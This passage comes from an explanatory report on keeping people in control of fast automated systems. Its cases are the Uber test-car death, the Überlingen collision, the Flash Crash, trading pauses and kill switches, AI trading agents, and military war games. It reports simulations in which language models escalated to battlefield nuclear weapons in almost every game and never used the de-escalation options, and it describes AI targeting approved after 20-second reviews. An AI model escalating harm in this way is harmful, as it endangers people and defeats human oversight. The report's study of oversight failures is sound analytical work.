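After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The crews shot down no more friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. The rule effectively took Patriot out of use, though no more missiles happened to come. Hawley accepts that close human control would overwhelm the operators when many missiles arrive at once.

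### The Uber test vehicle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 45 miles an hour. The software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, but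 it was too late to avoid her by braking.

Braking hard could still have reduced the force of the impact, but Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator when it could no longer avoid a crash. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking.

The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her less hard. A rough calculation supports this. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 60 metres to stop from 45 miles an hour.

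The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Marc Green, who writes on human factors, objects to this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. He argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine completions of the route, so the operator should not be named as the main cause. In *Death By Uber 3*, he adds that Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, although some employees had warned against it.

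The laboratory studies found that people who watch for rare failures miss more of them, but they did not find that everyone stops watching, so "inevitable" is too strong. Uber could still have expected some operators to look away. The car had a camera pointing at its operator, so supervisors could have checked short, random samples of the video and found out how often this happened before anyone died.

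### Überlingen

A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, after the people in charge trusted an automated system too little. The planes were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. Both had TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), found that only one controller was working in Zurich that night. For years, his employer had tolerated one controller resting during light traffic while the other worked. He noticed the danger too late to keep the aircraft a safe distance apart, and told the Tupolev to descend.

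The timeline combines the BFU's account of the Boeing with that of David Learmount, a journalist at FlightGlobal, for the Tupolev.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns the Boeing's crew of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
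| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew radio that they are descending on TCAS's instruction |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Both crews descended, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died. One of the Tupolev's pilots had pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but another had replied that the controller was guiding them down. If the crew had followed the TCAS instruction, the aircraft would have moved apart.

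The pilots had 36 seconds after the instruction to climb. That was enough time to follow a rule they already knew, but not to work out which instruction was right. The BFU found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the international regulations were ambiguous, so national authorities and manufacturers interpreted them differently.

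Always obeying the machine makes much more sense for TCAS than for Patriot. A TCAS error usually causes a needless climb or descent, while a Patriot error may kill a friendly crew. TCAS also coordinates two aircraft, so a crew that overrides it may fly into the path of a crew that obeys. The Tupolev's controller learned of the Boeing's TCAS instruction no earlier than 13 seconds before the collision.

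### Speed, design, staffing and training

Several things went wrong in every case, and speed was seldom the most important.

| Case | Speed | Design | Staffing | Training and procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | About 1,500 trades a second | No automatic limit on the router | Nobody assigned to check the installation | No rule for disconnecting a faulty system |
| Citigroup | Sales spread over a day | 711 warnings in one window and no hard block on total value | The usual monitoring team on leave | Covering desk did not usually watch such orders |
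| Patriot | About a minute to decide on the Tornado | Broad criteria, and an automatic mode that turned "ready" into "fire" | Inexperienced people in key posts | Rote drills and unquestioning trust |
| Uber | 5.6 seconds from detection to impact | No emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable | One operator instead of two | Weak supervision of operators |
| Überlingen | 36 seconds from the instruction to climb | TCAS poorly integrated with the rest of aviation | One controller on duty | Contradictory rules on TCAS |

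Speed mattered most at Knight, where a person could not have prevented the first losses and every further minute cost about $10 million. At Citigroup, the final window would have stayed open while the trader read it. The algorithm then sold slowly enough for the trader to find the mistake before it had sold 1% of the $189 billion that reached it. This is a good argument for slowing a machine down when its users can wait.

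The time available also determines which safeguards can work. Knight had days in which a second technician could have checked the servers, and then 45 minutes in which staff could have followed a rule to disconnect the router. The pilots over Überlingen had time only to follow a rule set in advance.

Automatic limits act faster than people, but they need a measurement that separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. A $444 billion order is obviously wrong from its size alone. Patriot's designers had no such easy test, because a landing aircraft could look like an incoming missile on radar. An automatic block on firing that was strict enough to protect every friendly aircraft might also have let real missiles through.

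### What investigations cannot show

Investigators study monitoring when it fails, so their reports do not show how often it works. Suppose monitors at one bank stop 99 out of every 100 serious errors and those at another stop 50. At either bank, an investigation of an error that got through would find that monitoring had failed. To compare the two banks, someone would also have to count the errors that the monitors stopped.

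Patriot is a partial exception because the Defense Science Board also counted successes. The crews that intercepted nine ballistic missiles had the same kind of training and trusted the same system as those that shot down the two aircraft. But these figures do not show how often operators correctly held their fire.

Knowing the outcome also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for not aborting the interceptor that hit the F/A-18. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and an obvious example of hindsight bias. Similarly, we can't judge whether Knight's staff were careless to ignore 97 emails without knowing how many harmless ones they received on an ordinary day.

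Investigators name different causes partly because they have different jobs. Financial regulators have to show that a firm broke a rule, so they look for missing controls. In the Tornado shootdown, US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the rules that the crew had followed. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases for a theory that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents.

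Some claims about what would have prevented an accident are more reliable than others. A working $4 billion block would certainly have stopped a $444 billion order. The SEC wrote more cautiously that a second check of Knight's eight servers "could have identified" the one the technician missed. That would have depended on the second technician looking at all eight.

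## Market records: the 2010 Flash Crash, subsecond price moves and automatic pauses

Exchanges record every trade, whereas accident investigators mostly see failures. Researchers can therefore compare a crash with the ordinary days before it and count small disturbances that nobody investigated.

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. In high-frequency trading, a firm's computers post, change and cancel such offers many times a second. A firm might offer to buy a share at $10.00 and sell it at $10.01, earning a cent when other traders accept both offers. It may also notice a price change on one exchange and trade on another before the offers there adjust. It usually holds a position for seconds or minutes and makes very little on each trade, so it needs to make many trades. *Is high-frequency trading inducing changes in market microstructure and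 dynamics?* (2010) dates the boom in high-frequency trading to 2005, when the SEC revised its trading rules. People write the programs and set their limits, but nobody approves individual orders, so people are at best on the loop.

### The Flash Crash by the clock

On 6 May 2010, US markets were already falling on bad news from Europe. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades on the Chicago exchange CME. Each contract was worth about $55,000.

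Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, wrote the main official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, with the SEC. The timeline combines passages that *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes with others from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

| New York time | Event |
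|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund company starts an automatic program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | The futures price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but end up with only about 200 more than they started with |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the morning's level, and CME's computers pause trading |
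| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the futures price steadies |
| 2:40–3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices |
| 3:08 | The futures price is almost back to where it was before the drop |

The fund's program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Tying sales to volume normally prevents a seller from overwhelming the buyers. But high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which increased the volume without adding buyers who meant to keep them. If 50,000 contracts are traded in a minute, such a program's target for the next minute is 4,500. If the same contracts circulate until the volume reaches 150,000, the target is 13,500.

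According to the official report, the fund had made a similar sale before, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took account of price and time. It took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts that time, but sold the same number in about 20 minutes on 6 May.

CME's pause started automatically because pending orders would have moved the price too far. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. The exchange then held an auction, as it does at the start of each day, to set the price at which trading would restart. The five seconds gave new buyers time to place orders, but hardly enough for anyone to find out what was wrong. The timing makes it likely that the pause caused the recovery, though a single crash isn't enough to prove it.

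Shares had no equivalent pause. The market-wide halt required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by a little over 9%. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which gave staff time to check their data and risks before resuming. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but it made the collapse worse because the rest of the market kept trading. When many firms stopped at once, few buyers remained for those still selling, and some orders were matched with placeholder offers at prices as low as a cent.

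### The dispute over causes

The regulators blamed the large sale and the rapid trading that followed. CME Group replied that the fund had been legitimately protecting a $75 billion portfolio. The fund's contracts made up less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and the fund sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

These figures don't rule out the program as a cause of the crash. High-frequency traders sold far more than the fund, but they also bought almost as much, so their sales raised the total without putting much downward pressure on the price. The fund sold about 35,000 contracts before the price reached its low. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every account that traded the E-mini on 6 May and the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts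 net. Other traders had to buy the rest, and they would do so only at a lower price.

They also found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash as they had on the previous days, while the market makers' behaviour changed. A supervisor watching the high-frequency programs for unusual behaviour might therefore have found nothing wrong during the worst minutes of the crash.

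Nanex, a market data company, blamed large bursts of price quotes and delayed data feeds for the crash. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) describes Nanex's argument that the fund's program only posted offers for others to accept, so it added to the orders available in the market rather than using them up. But a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that about half the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

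In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in west London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. The CFTC alleged that on 6 May 2010 his program kept up to $200 million of such sell orders in the market for more than two hours. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. His program stopped about five minutes before the market reached its low. It may have weakened the market by then, but the plea doesn't establish that he caused the crash. The authorities took almost five years to charge him, although the exchange had a record of every order.

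### Price moves shorter than a reaction

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012, revised 2013), searched US share prices for much smaller crashes and jumps. They counted a move if it took less than 1.5 seconds, exceeded 0.8%, and included at least ten consecutive price changes in the same direction. They found 18,520 such moves from 2006 to 2011, an average of more than ten per trading day.

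"Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time" argues that markets behave differently at speeds too fast for people to react to. The sizes of price moves lasting more than a second followed a power law, meaning that each doubling in size reduced the frequency by the same factor. For jumps, the pattern began to break down when the analysis included moves shorter than about 950 milliseconds; for crashes, the threshold was about 650 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in danger.

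Their explanation is that fast programs have to be simple and so tend to crowd into the same strategies. In their model, a trader who looks at the last *m* price moves has 2^(*m*+1) strategies to choose from. With *m* = 3 there are only 16, so 1,000 traders must share them, about 60 to each. Large groups then buy or sell together, and price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders, so doubling the traders doubles the swings. With *m* = 12 there are 8,192 strategies and crowding is rare. Swings then grow only with the square root of the number of traders, so doubling the traders increases them by about 41%.

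Golub and colleagues gave a more ordinary explanation. They examined 5,140 of these events from four turbulent months and traced 68% to intermarket sweep orders. A US exchange normally can't fill an order at a worse price than another exchange displays. A trader who marks an order as a sweep takes responsibility for those better prices by sending separate orders to the other exchanges, so the first exchange can fill the order immediately. But the rules protect only the best price on each exchange, so a large sweep can fill at worse and worse prices on one exchange even when better ones remain elsewhere. On 7 October 2008, 58 trades, all but the first marked as sweeps, took Goldman Sachs shares down by $1.89 in less than 400 milliseconds, and the price recovered at once.

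Johnson and colleagues had argued that a faulty rule about crashes was an unlikely cause, because upward jumps were about as common as crashes. This is no evidence against sweep orders, which can move prices in either direction. One large order can also finish in a fraction of a second without many programs interacting. Still, the label shows how a trade took place but not why somebody sent the order, and Golub and colleagues could not classify 28% of the events. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared several years and found that liquidity, the supply of offers to trade with, plays the dominant role, which is compatible with both explanations.

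Whatever the cause, the average event in Golub and colleagues' sample lasted 0.41 seconds, so a person could investigate it afterwards but not stop it.

### The race for speed

In the early 2010s, a company was building a $300 million transatlantic cable to speed up communication by 5 milliseconds. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim explain why such spending can benefit traders but be of little use to anyone else. When stock-index futures rise in Chicago, offers in New York to sell a fund that tracks the same index are briefly too cheap. The first trader to reach them makes the profit, and one who arrives a microsecond later gets nothing. The price would have adjusted almost as soon anyway. Firms that post offers expect these losses, so they charge everyone slightly more.

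Budish and colleagues found that the typical opportunity between Chicago futures and the New York fund lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but was worth about as much. Ordinary competition should have reduced the profits as traders became faster, but here it raised the speed needed to earn them instead.

Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill measured these races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They used London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts to trade, so they could identify losers as well as winners. Shares in a typical large company had about one race a minute, most often lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The races cost roughly 0.005% of the value of all trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade.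 Across the world's share markets, about $5 billion a year was at stake.

Finextra's *Top Bank official calls for speed limits on high frequency trading* describes a 2011 speech by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England. Haldane accepted that high-frequency trading may have had the benefit of narrowing the gap between buying and selling prices, but he wanted regulators to consider speed limits because it also seemed to make extreme price moves more common.

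The race for speed gives firms a reason to drop any step that takes time, including safety checks. Some US traders sent orders through a broker's connection while bypassing the broker's risk controls, partly to save time, until the SEC banned this in November 2010. A firm that added checks on its own might lose every race, but a rule that applied to all firms would slow its rivals too. Budish and colleagues proposed collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then filling them all at one price, so that arriving a microsecond early would rarely matter.

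### Pauses, limits and alerts

Within weeks of the Flash Crash, the SEC and the exchanges were preparing to pause trading in individual shares after large price moves. The table shows the main safeguards now in use and what people do in each.

| Safeguard | What it does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Blocks orders above a set size or value | Choose the limit beforehand |
| US price band | Prevents trades too far from the average price of the last five minutes, and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds | Reconsider their orders during the pause |
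| US market-wide halt | Stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, again at 13%, and for the day at 20% | Reconsider their orders during the halt |
| Kill switch | Cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones | Usually decide when to use it |
| EU alert rule | Requires trading firms' systems to raise an alert within five seconds of a problem | Judge the alert and act |
| Speed bump | Delays orders by a fraction of a millisecond on some exchanges | Nothing, because the delay is too short |

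A speed bump reduces the advantage of being slightly faster. The best-known one, on the US exchange IEX, delays orders by 350 microseconds, less than a thousandth of the time the chess grandmaster needs. It is therefore much easier to slow a machine enough to change how firms compete than to slow it enough for a person to follow.

Even if an alert reached a person within five seconds, which is quick, a program as fast as Knight Capital's router could make 7,500 trades in that time. The person would then have to decide whether the alert was real. Pre-trade limits avoid these delays, and the Citigroup accident is probably the clearest argument for them.

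Pausing only part of a connected market can cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, US markets opened in turmoil and SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With some shares paused or not yet open, traders could not tell what a basket was worth or protect themselves against losses, so many stopped trading. One fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell about 26%, while the index fell about 5%. The exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause.

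People may also rush to sell before a halt locks them in, which economists call the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts, which paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, trading resumed after the first pause, and the market's fall reached 7% within about two minutes. The market had been open for less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. The market was already weak, so the rule did not cause the whole fall, but the small gap between the limits gave people good reason to sell quickly.

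The US limits are wider. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% halt took effect on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market. Its members were judging their own rules, but the market did not reach the 13% limit on any of those days.

### Trading agents in 2026

Most fast trading programs follow fairly simple rules. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) considers "deep trading agents", neural networks that would choose strategies as well as carry them out. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to financial stability. He worries that a tiny change in prices might switch an agent from buying to selling heavily, and that a person could not tell whether it had made an error or found something important in the data. Agents might also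 become too alike, or learn to profit by making a shock worse. He wants firms to give agents automatic loss limits and human overseers with a kill switch.

These warnings were about future risks. In October 2025, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, Les Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By April 2026, the Bank warned in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly".

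Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, went further that June in *Agents of change* (2026). She says trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but thinks this could change quickly. She calls it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do. Instead, she asks whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that could limit trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a collapse. Phoebe Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, describes this as a possible shift, because the Bank had long said that existing rules were enough. Breeden's staff are also working on simulations of how agents' design might cause herding. The BIS's *Project Logos* studies herding by comparing language-model agents with simpler rule-based ones.

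A simulation published in October suggests that the obvious remedy, using more varied AI models, would not prevent agents from all selling at once. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, models AI agents that manage ordinary people's savings, in steps of one trading day. The number of independent opinions among a very large number of agents is:

1 ÷ [(1 − p) × (c + (1 − c) × H)]

Here p is the share of variation in agents' views that comes from each client's circumstances, c is the share of the remaining variation common to all AI providers, and H measures how concentrated the providers are. With Kohli's values of 0.4, 0.48 and 0.66, the answer is about 2, no matter how many millions of clients there are. With countless equal providers, H would fall to 0, but the answer would rise only to 3.5.

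Yet these shared opinions mostly led agents to move money from one share to another. Market-wide selling came from automatic rules that made many agents sell when prices fell or became more volatile. When agents managed 5% of the market, their trading pushed prices down by at least 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. Using more providers changed this figure by only 0.2%. Combining varied selling thresholds, sales spread over several days and a limit on the agents' share of trading reduced the figure by 63%.

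Having more providers reduced the effect on prices when one of them failed. False information fed to a provider serving 80% of agents lowered prices by up to 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it was fed to one of ten equal providers.

The danger was also hard to see in ordinary statistics. The simulated market's annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% with agents managing 15% of the market. But when Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10%, the market fell 8.6 percentage points further. The size of these effects depends on his assumptions, such as half of the agents cutting their holdings when volatility rises, and nobody yet knows how closely real agents will match those assumptions.

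Agents that think alike can also improve a market. In the simulations in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices stayed closer to an asset's true value as language-model agents with accurate information replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites another simulation in which agents that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together. It also finds that none of the academic trading designs it rated includes the controls that market rules require.

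Many professional traders expect to keep their jobs for some time. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that they cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in believing this, but their reasons concern trust more than ability, so more capable models would not necessarily change their minds.

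### What other fields lack

Markets are unusually easy to protect with automatic rules. A price is a single number that everyone can see, but a hospital has no such number to show whether an AI's diagnoses are going wrong. An exchange can also halt trading for all its customers at once, while AI agents working across many companies' systems may have no common operator who can stop them. Pausing trading for five minutes usually does little damage, unlike losing control of an aircraft for that long.

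Markets are most unusual in that an exchange can sometimes undo trades. After the Flash Crash, US exchanges cancelled trades made at least 60% away from their earlier prices, but someone who had sold at half price still had to accept the loss. By contrast, a military crew cannot undo an interceptor's hit on an aircraft, and a company cannot recall private data once strangers have copied it.

Some organisations can create a similar safeguard, for example by holding large payments for an hour or keeping deleted files for a month. They can then let a machine act immediately and still reverse its mistakes if somebody finds them within that time.

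## War games, military exercises and reports of targeting at speed

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, fear a battlefield where machines respond to machines. They compare this to the Flash Crash, but point out that a war, unlike a stock market, has no authority that can pause both sides. They expect competition for speed to push armed forces to remove people from decisions to fire, even if everyone would be safer with people involved.

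In 2016, Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber warfare. He conceded that this might not last against a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are".

### Why each side might remove people

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether a person must approve every shot. If only one side drops this rule, it fights faster, so it gains 3 points and its rival loses 3. Each side that drops the rule also makes an accidental war more likely, which takes 1 point from each of them. The table gives A's total first and B's second.

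| | B keeps human approval | B removes it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| A removes it | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by removing human approval whether B keeps its own (2 instead of 0) or removes it (−2 instead of −4). The same is true for B, so both remove it and get −2, although they would each get 0 if both kept it.

The numbers are invented, but in general a side benefits from removing human approval when it gains more from speed than it loses from accidents caused by its own machines. The argument therefore fails if speed brings little advantage. A country that is sure it could retaliate after any attack can wait. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argued that leaders are more likely to automate nuclear forces when they are less confident in their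 ability to retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) likewise treats this ability as the main influence on whether AI is destabilising.

The argument also fails if accidents do enough damage. Altmann and Sauer accept that armies have a selfish reason to keep people involved, because machines could rapidly destroy their own side's forces. Horowitz warned that fighting at machine speed can make an army lose a conflict faster as well as win it faster.

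Accidents may be much more likely when both sides automate, because nobody can test beforehand how two rivals' machines will interact. In one of Altmann and Sauer's examples, a swarm of drones mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and counter-attacks within a split second. If this risk lowers each side's score by another 3 points when both automate, both get −5. A side whose rival has already automated then does better to keep human approval and get −4. The dilemma becomes a game of chicken, in which each side wants to automate first and make sure the other knows it.

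GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* introduces Horowitz's work on arms races and escalation in a crisis. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) retells his example of the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy could have programmed ships to fire on any Soviet vessel that crossed the blockade, and told Moscow that they would not wait for his order. The threat might have been convincing, like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. But Horowitz doubts that armed forces would willingly give up so much control in a crisis.

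Rivals who expect to meet again have another reason for restraint. In the original table, a side that removes approval gains 2 points once, then loses 2 in every later crisis because its rival does the same. It does better to keep approval if the chance of another crisis is always above one half. This restraint depends on the rival being able to see the change, which may be only a software setting. A country that loses the first crisis badly may also not get another chance to respond.

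Finally, the argument applies only when both sides can compete on speed. Altmann and Sauer say their escalation mechanism doesn't apply when the opponent has no such weapons. Much of the reported use of AI in targeting comes from wars against opponents without them, so competition with an equal doesn't explain it well.

### Incoming missiles and planned strikes

Some attacks arrive too fast for a person to review each decision to fire. An anti-ship missile flying at three times the speed of sound arrives about 25 seconds after radar detects it 25 kilometres away. Armed forces have long had defences that can identify and fire at such targets on their own. Altmann and Sauer note that these systems are stationary or fixed to ships and trailers, fire at objects rather than people, and repeat programmed actions within narrow limits. People make their judgement when they set the limits and switch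 the system on. Even so, Patriot systems shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

Warnings of nuclear attack leave more time. During the Cold War, ballistic missiles took between 10 and 30 minutes to arrive, and both superpowers had false alarms. Altmann and Sauer mention alarms caused by sunlight reflected off clouds and by training tapes accidentally loaded into a warning system. Each time, people double-checked and did not retaliate. So even ten minutes can be enough for useful review, although false alarms that ended well don't show how likely people were to get one wrong.

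In a planned strike, the attacker chooses the pace. It may miss an opportunity by waiting a day, but it will seldom lose a ship. The attacker's choices can also leave the other side less time to decide. Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation researcher whom Keating interviewed, imagines that a long-range US missile with a conventional warhead fails to launch against a Chinese target, so an AI system reassigns the attack to a submarine just off the coast. That is efficient, but China may have seconds instead of minutes to work out whether the attack is nuclear.

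### What players did in war games

The best-known war game on this question comes from RAND, a US research organisation, which published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* in 2020. The game was set in a future Asia where China was the dominant power. The United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, who led the project, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

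The machines escalated in ways that the players had not expected and could not manage. The researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone much caring, but the conflict went on to kill people, and the first deaths changed the mood of the game. Players also switched their weapons to different autonomy settings to show resolve. This resembles the blockade example, and it means a government might remove human approval even if its weapons gained nothing from the extra speed.

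RAND called the study exploratory and asked for more games. The study had no matching game with slower machines, so nobody can say how much of the escalation came from speed. Any war game about future weapons also requires someone to decide how the machines behave, and that decision can determine the result.

In a larger experiment, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play US officials in a crisis near Taiwan. Chinese vessels were crowding an American carrier group, whose crews could not respond quickly enough. The teams could recommend a new AI defence system in one of three modes: the AI chooses targets and fires, the AI chooses targets and a person fires, or a person does both. According to their briefing, full autonomy would make the system 25–30% more effective in combat.

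The researchers told teams, at random, that the system judged threats correctly either 70–85% or 95–99% of the time, and that its crew had either basic or thorough training. Neither difference had a significant effect on the teams' choices. If officials ignore such information, they may delegate as readily to a bad system as to a good one. But each comparison had only about 24 teams per group, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 30 percentage points in how often teams chose a given mode.

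Keating, a journalist at Vox, took part in a later version that Stanford's Hoover Institution ran in autumn 2025. In his group, congressional-style staffers and China specialists played senior Chinese commanders whose AI system had been 95% accurate in tests. Every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. This counts against the idea that pressure always leads people to delegate, though the players were in a Washington conference room and faced no real attack.

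In that game, the script had the system malfunction and kill American sailors or soldiers even with a human in the loop. In the 2024 version, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it killed Chinese fishermen. Both games therefore tested how people choose a mode and respond to an accident, not whether a person asked to approve the shot would have stopped it.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play out simulated nuclear crises against each other, with no human players. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the models used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost every game. The models had eight ways to de-escalate, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and used none of them in 21 games.

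Payne did not vary the amount of human control, so his games cannot show how much safer a person would have made them. Keating notes that other researchers have led models to recommend milder actions by changing the prompts. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed AI players, and conclude in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody knows the source of the escalation. Such games often have few runs and many uncontrolled variables.

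### Plans in seconds

Exercises can measure speed and quality more directly. In 2025 the US Air Force held a series of trials near Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Operators and software proposed responses to the same battle problems. In one trial, the software produced its options in under ten seconds, while people took about 16 minutes. An Air Force general said that not all of the software's options were viable.

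The third trial's results were more impressive. The Air Force reported that people took about 19 minutes and only 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software was up to 90% faster, which would mean about two minutes, and 97% of the best program's plans were valid. This compares the best program with human teams in general, so the average program presumably had a smaller lead.

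If these figures hold in combat, a commander who picked one of the best program's plans without reading it would get an unusable one about 3% of the time. A human plan picked at random would be unusable far more often. The commander could also use the 17 minutes saved to review the program's plan properly, but an opponent with similar software may act in that time. The trials tested whether a plan would work, and a tactically valid plan can still start a war.

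### Twenty seconds for each target

The most detailed public account of rapid human review in war concerns Israel's campaign in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and described himself as a stamp of approval. According to the sources, the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

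The army denied this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts contradict each other on what the reviewers did, and outsiders have no review records to check them against.

If the officers' figures are correct, reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would have taken one person about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. About 3,700 of those people would have been listed by mistake, and checking each person's sex would have caught few of the errors. Reviewing each person for half an hour would have taken 18,500 hours, which 40 analysts could have completed in under twelve weeks. An army at war can find 40 analysts, so the number of targets alone did not rule out a longer review, though even half an hour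 might be too little to judge whether someone is a militant.

The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors to help people find targets. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an American targeting officer thought he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which would cut the time for each from two minutes to 45 seconds. The number of approvals doesn't show whether an officer is faster because the evidence is already on one screen, in which case they may judge just as well as before, or because they trust the software's label, which is automation bias.

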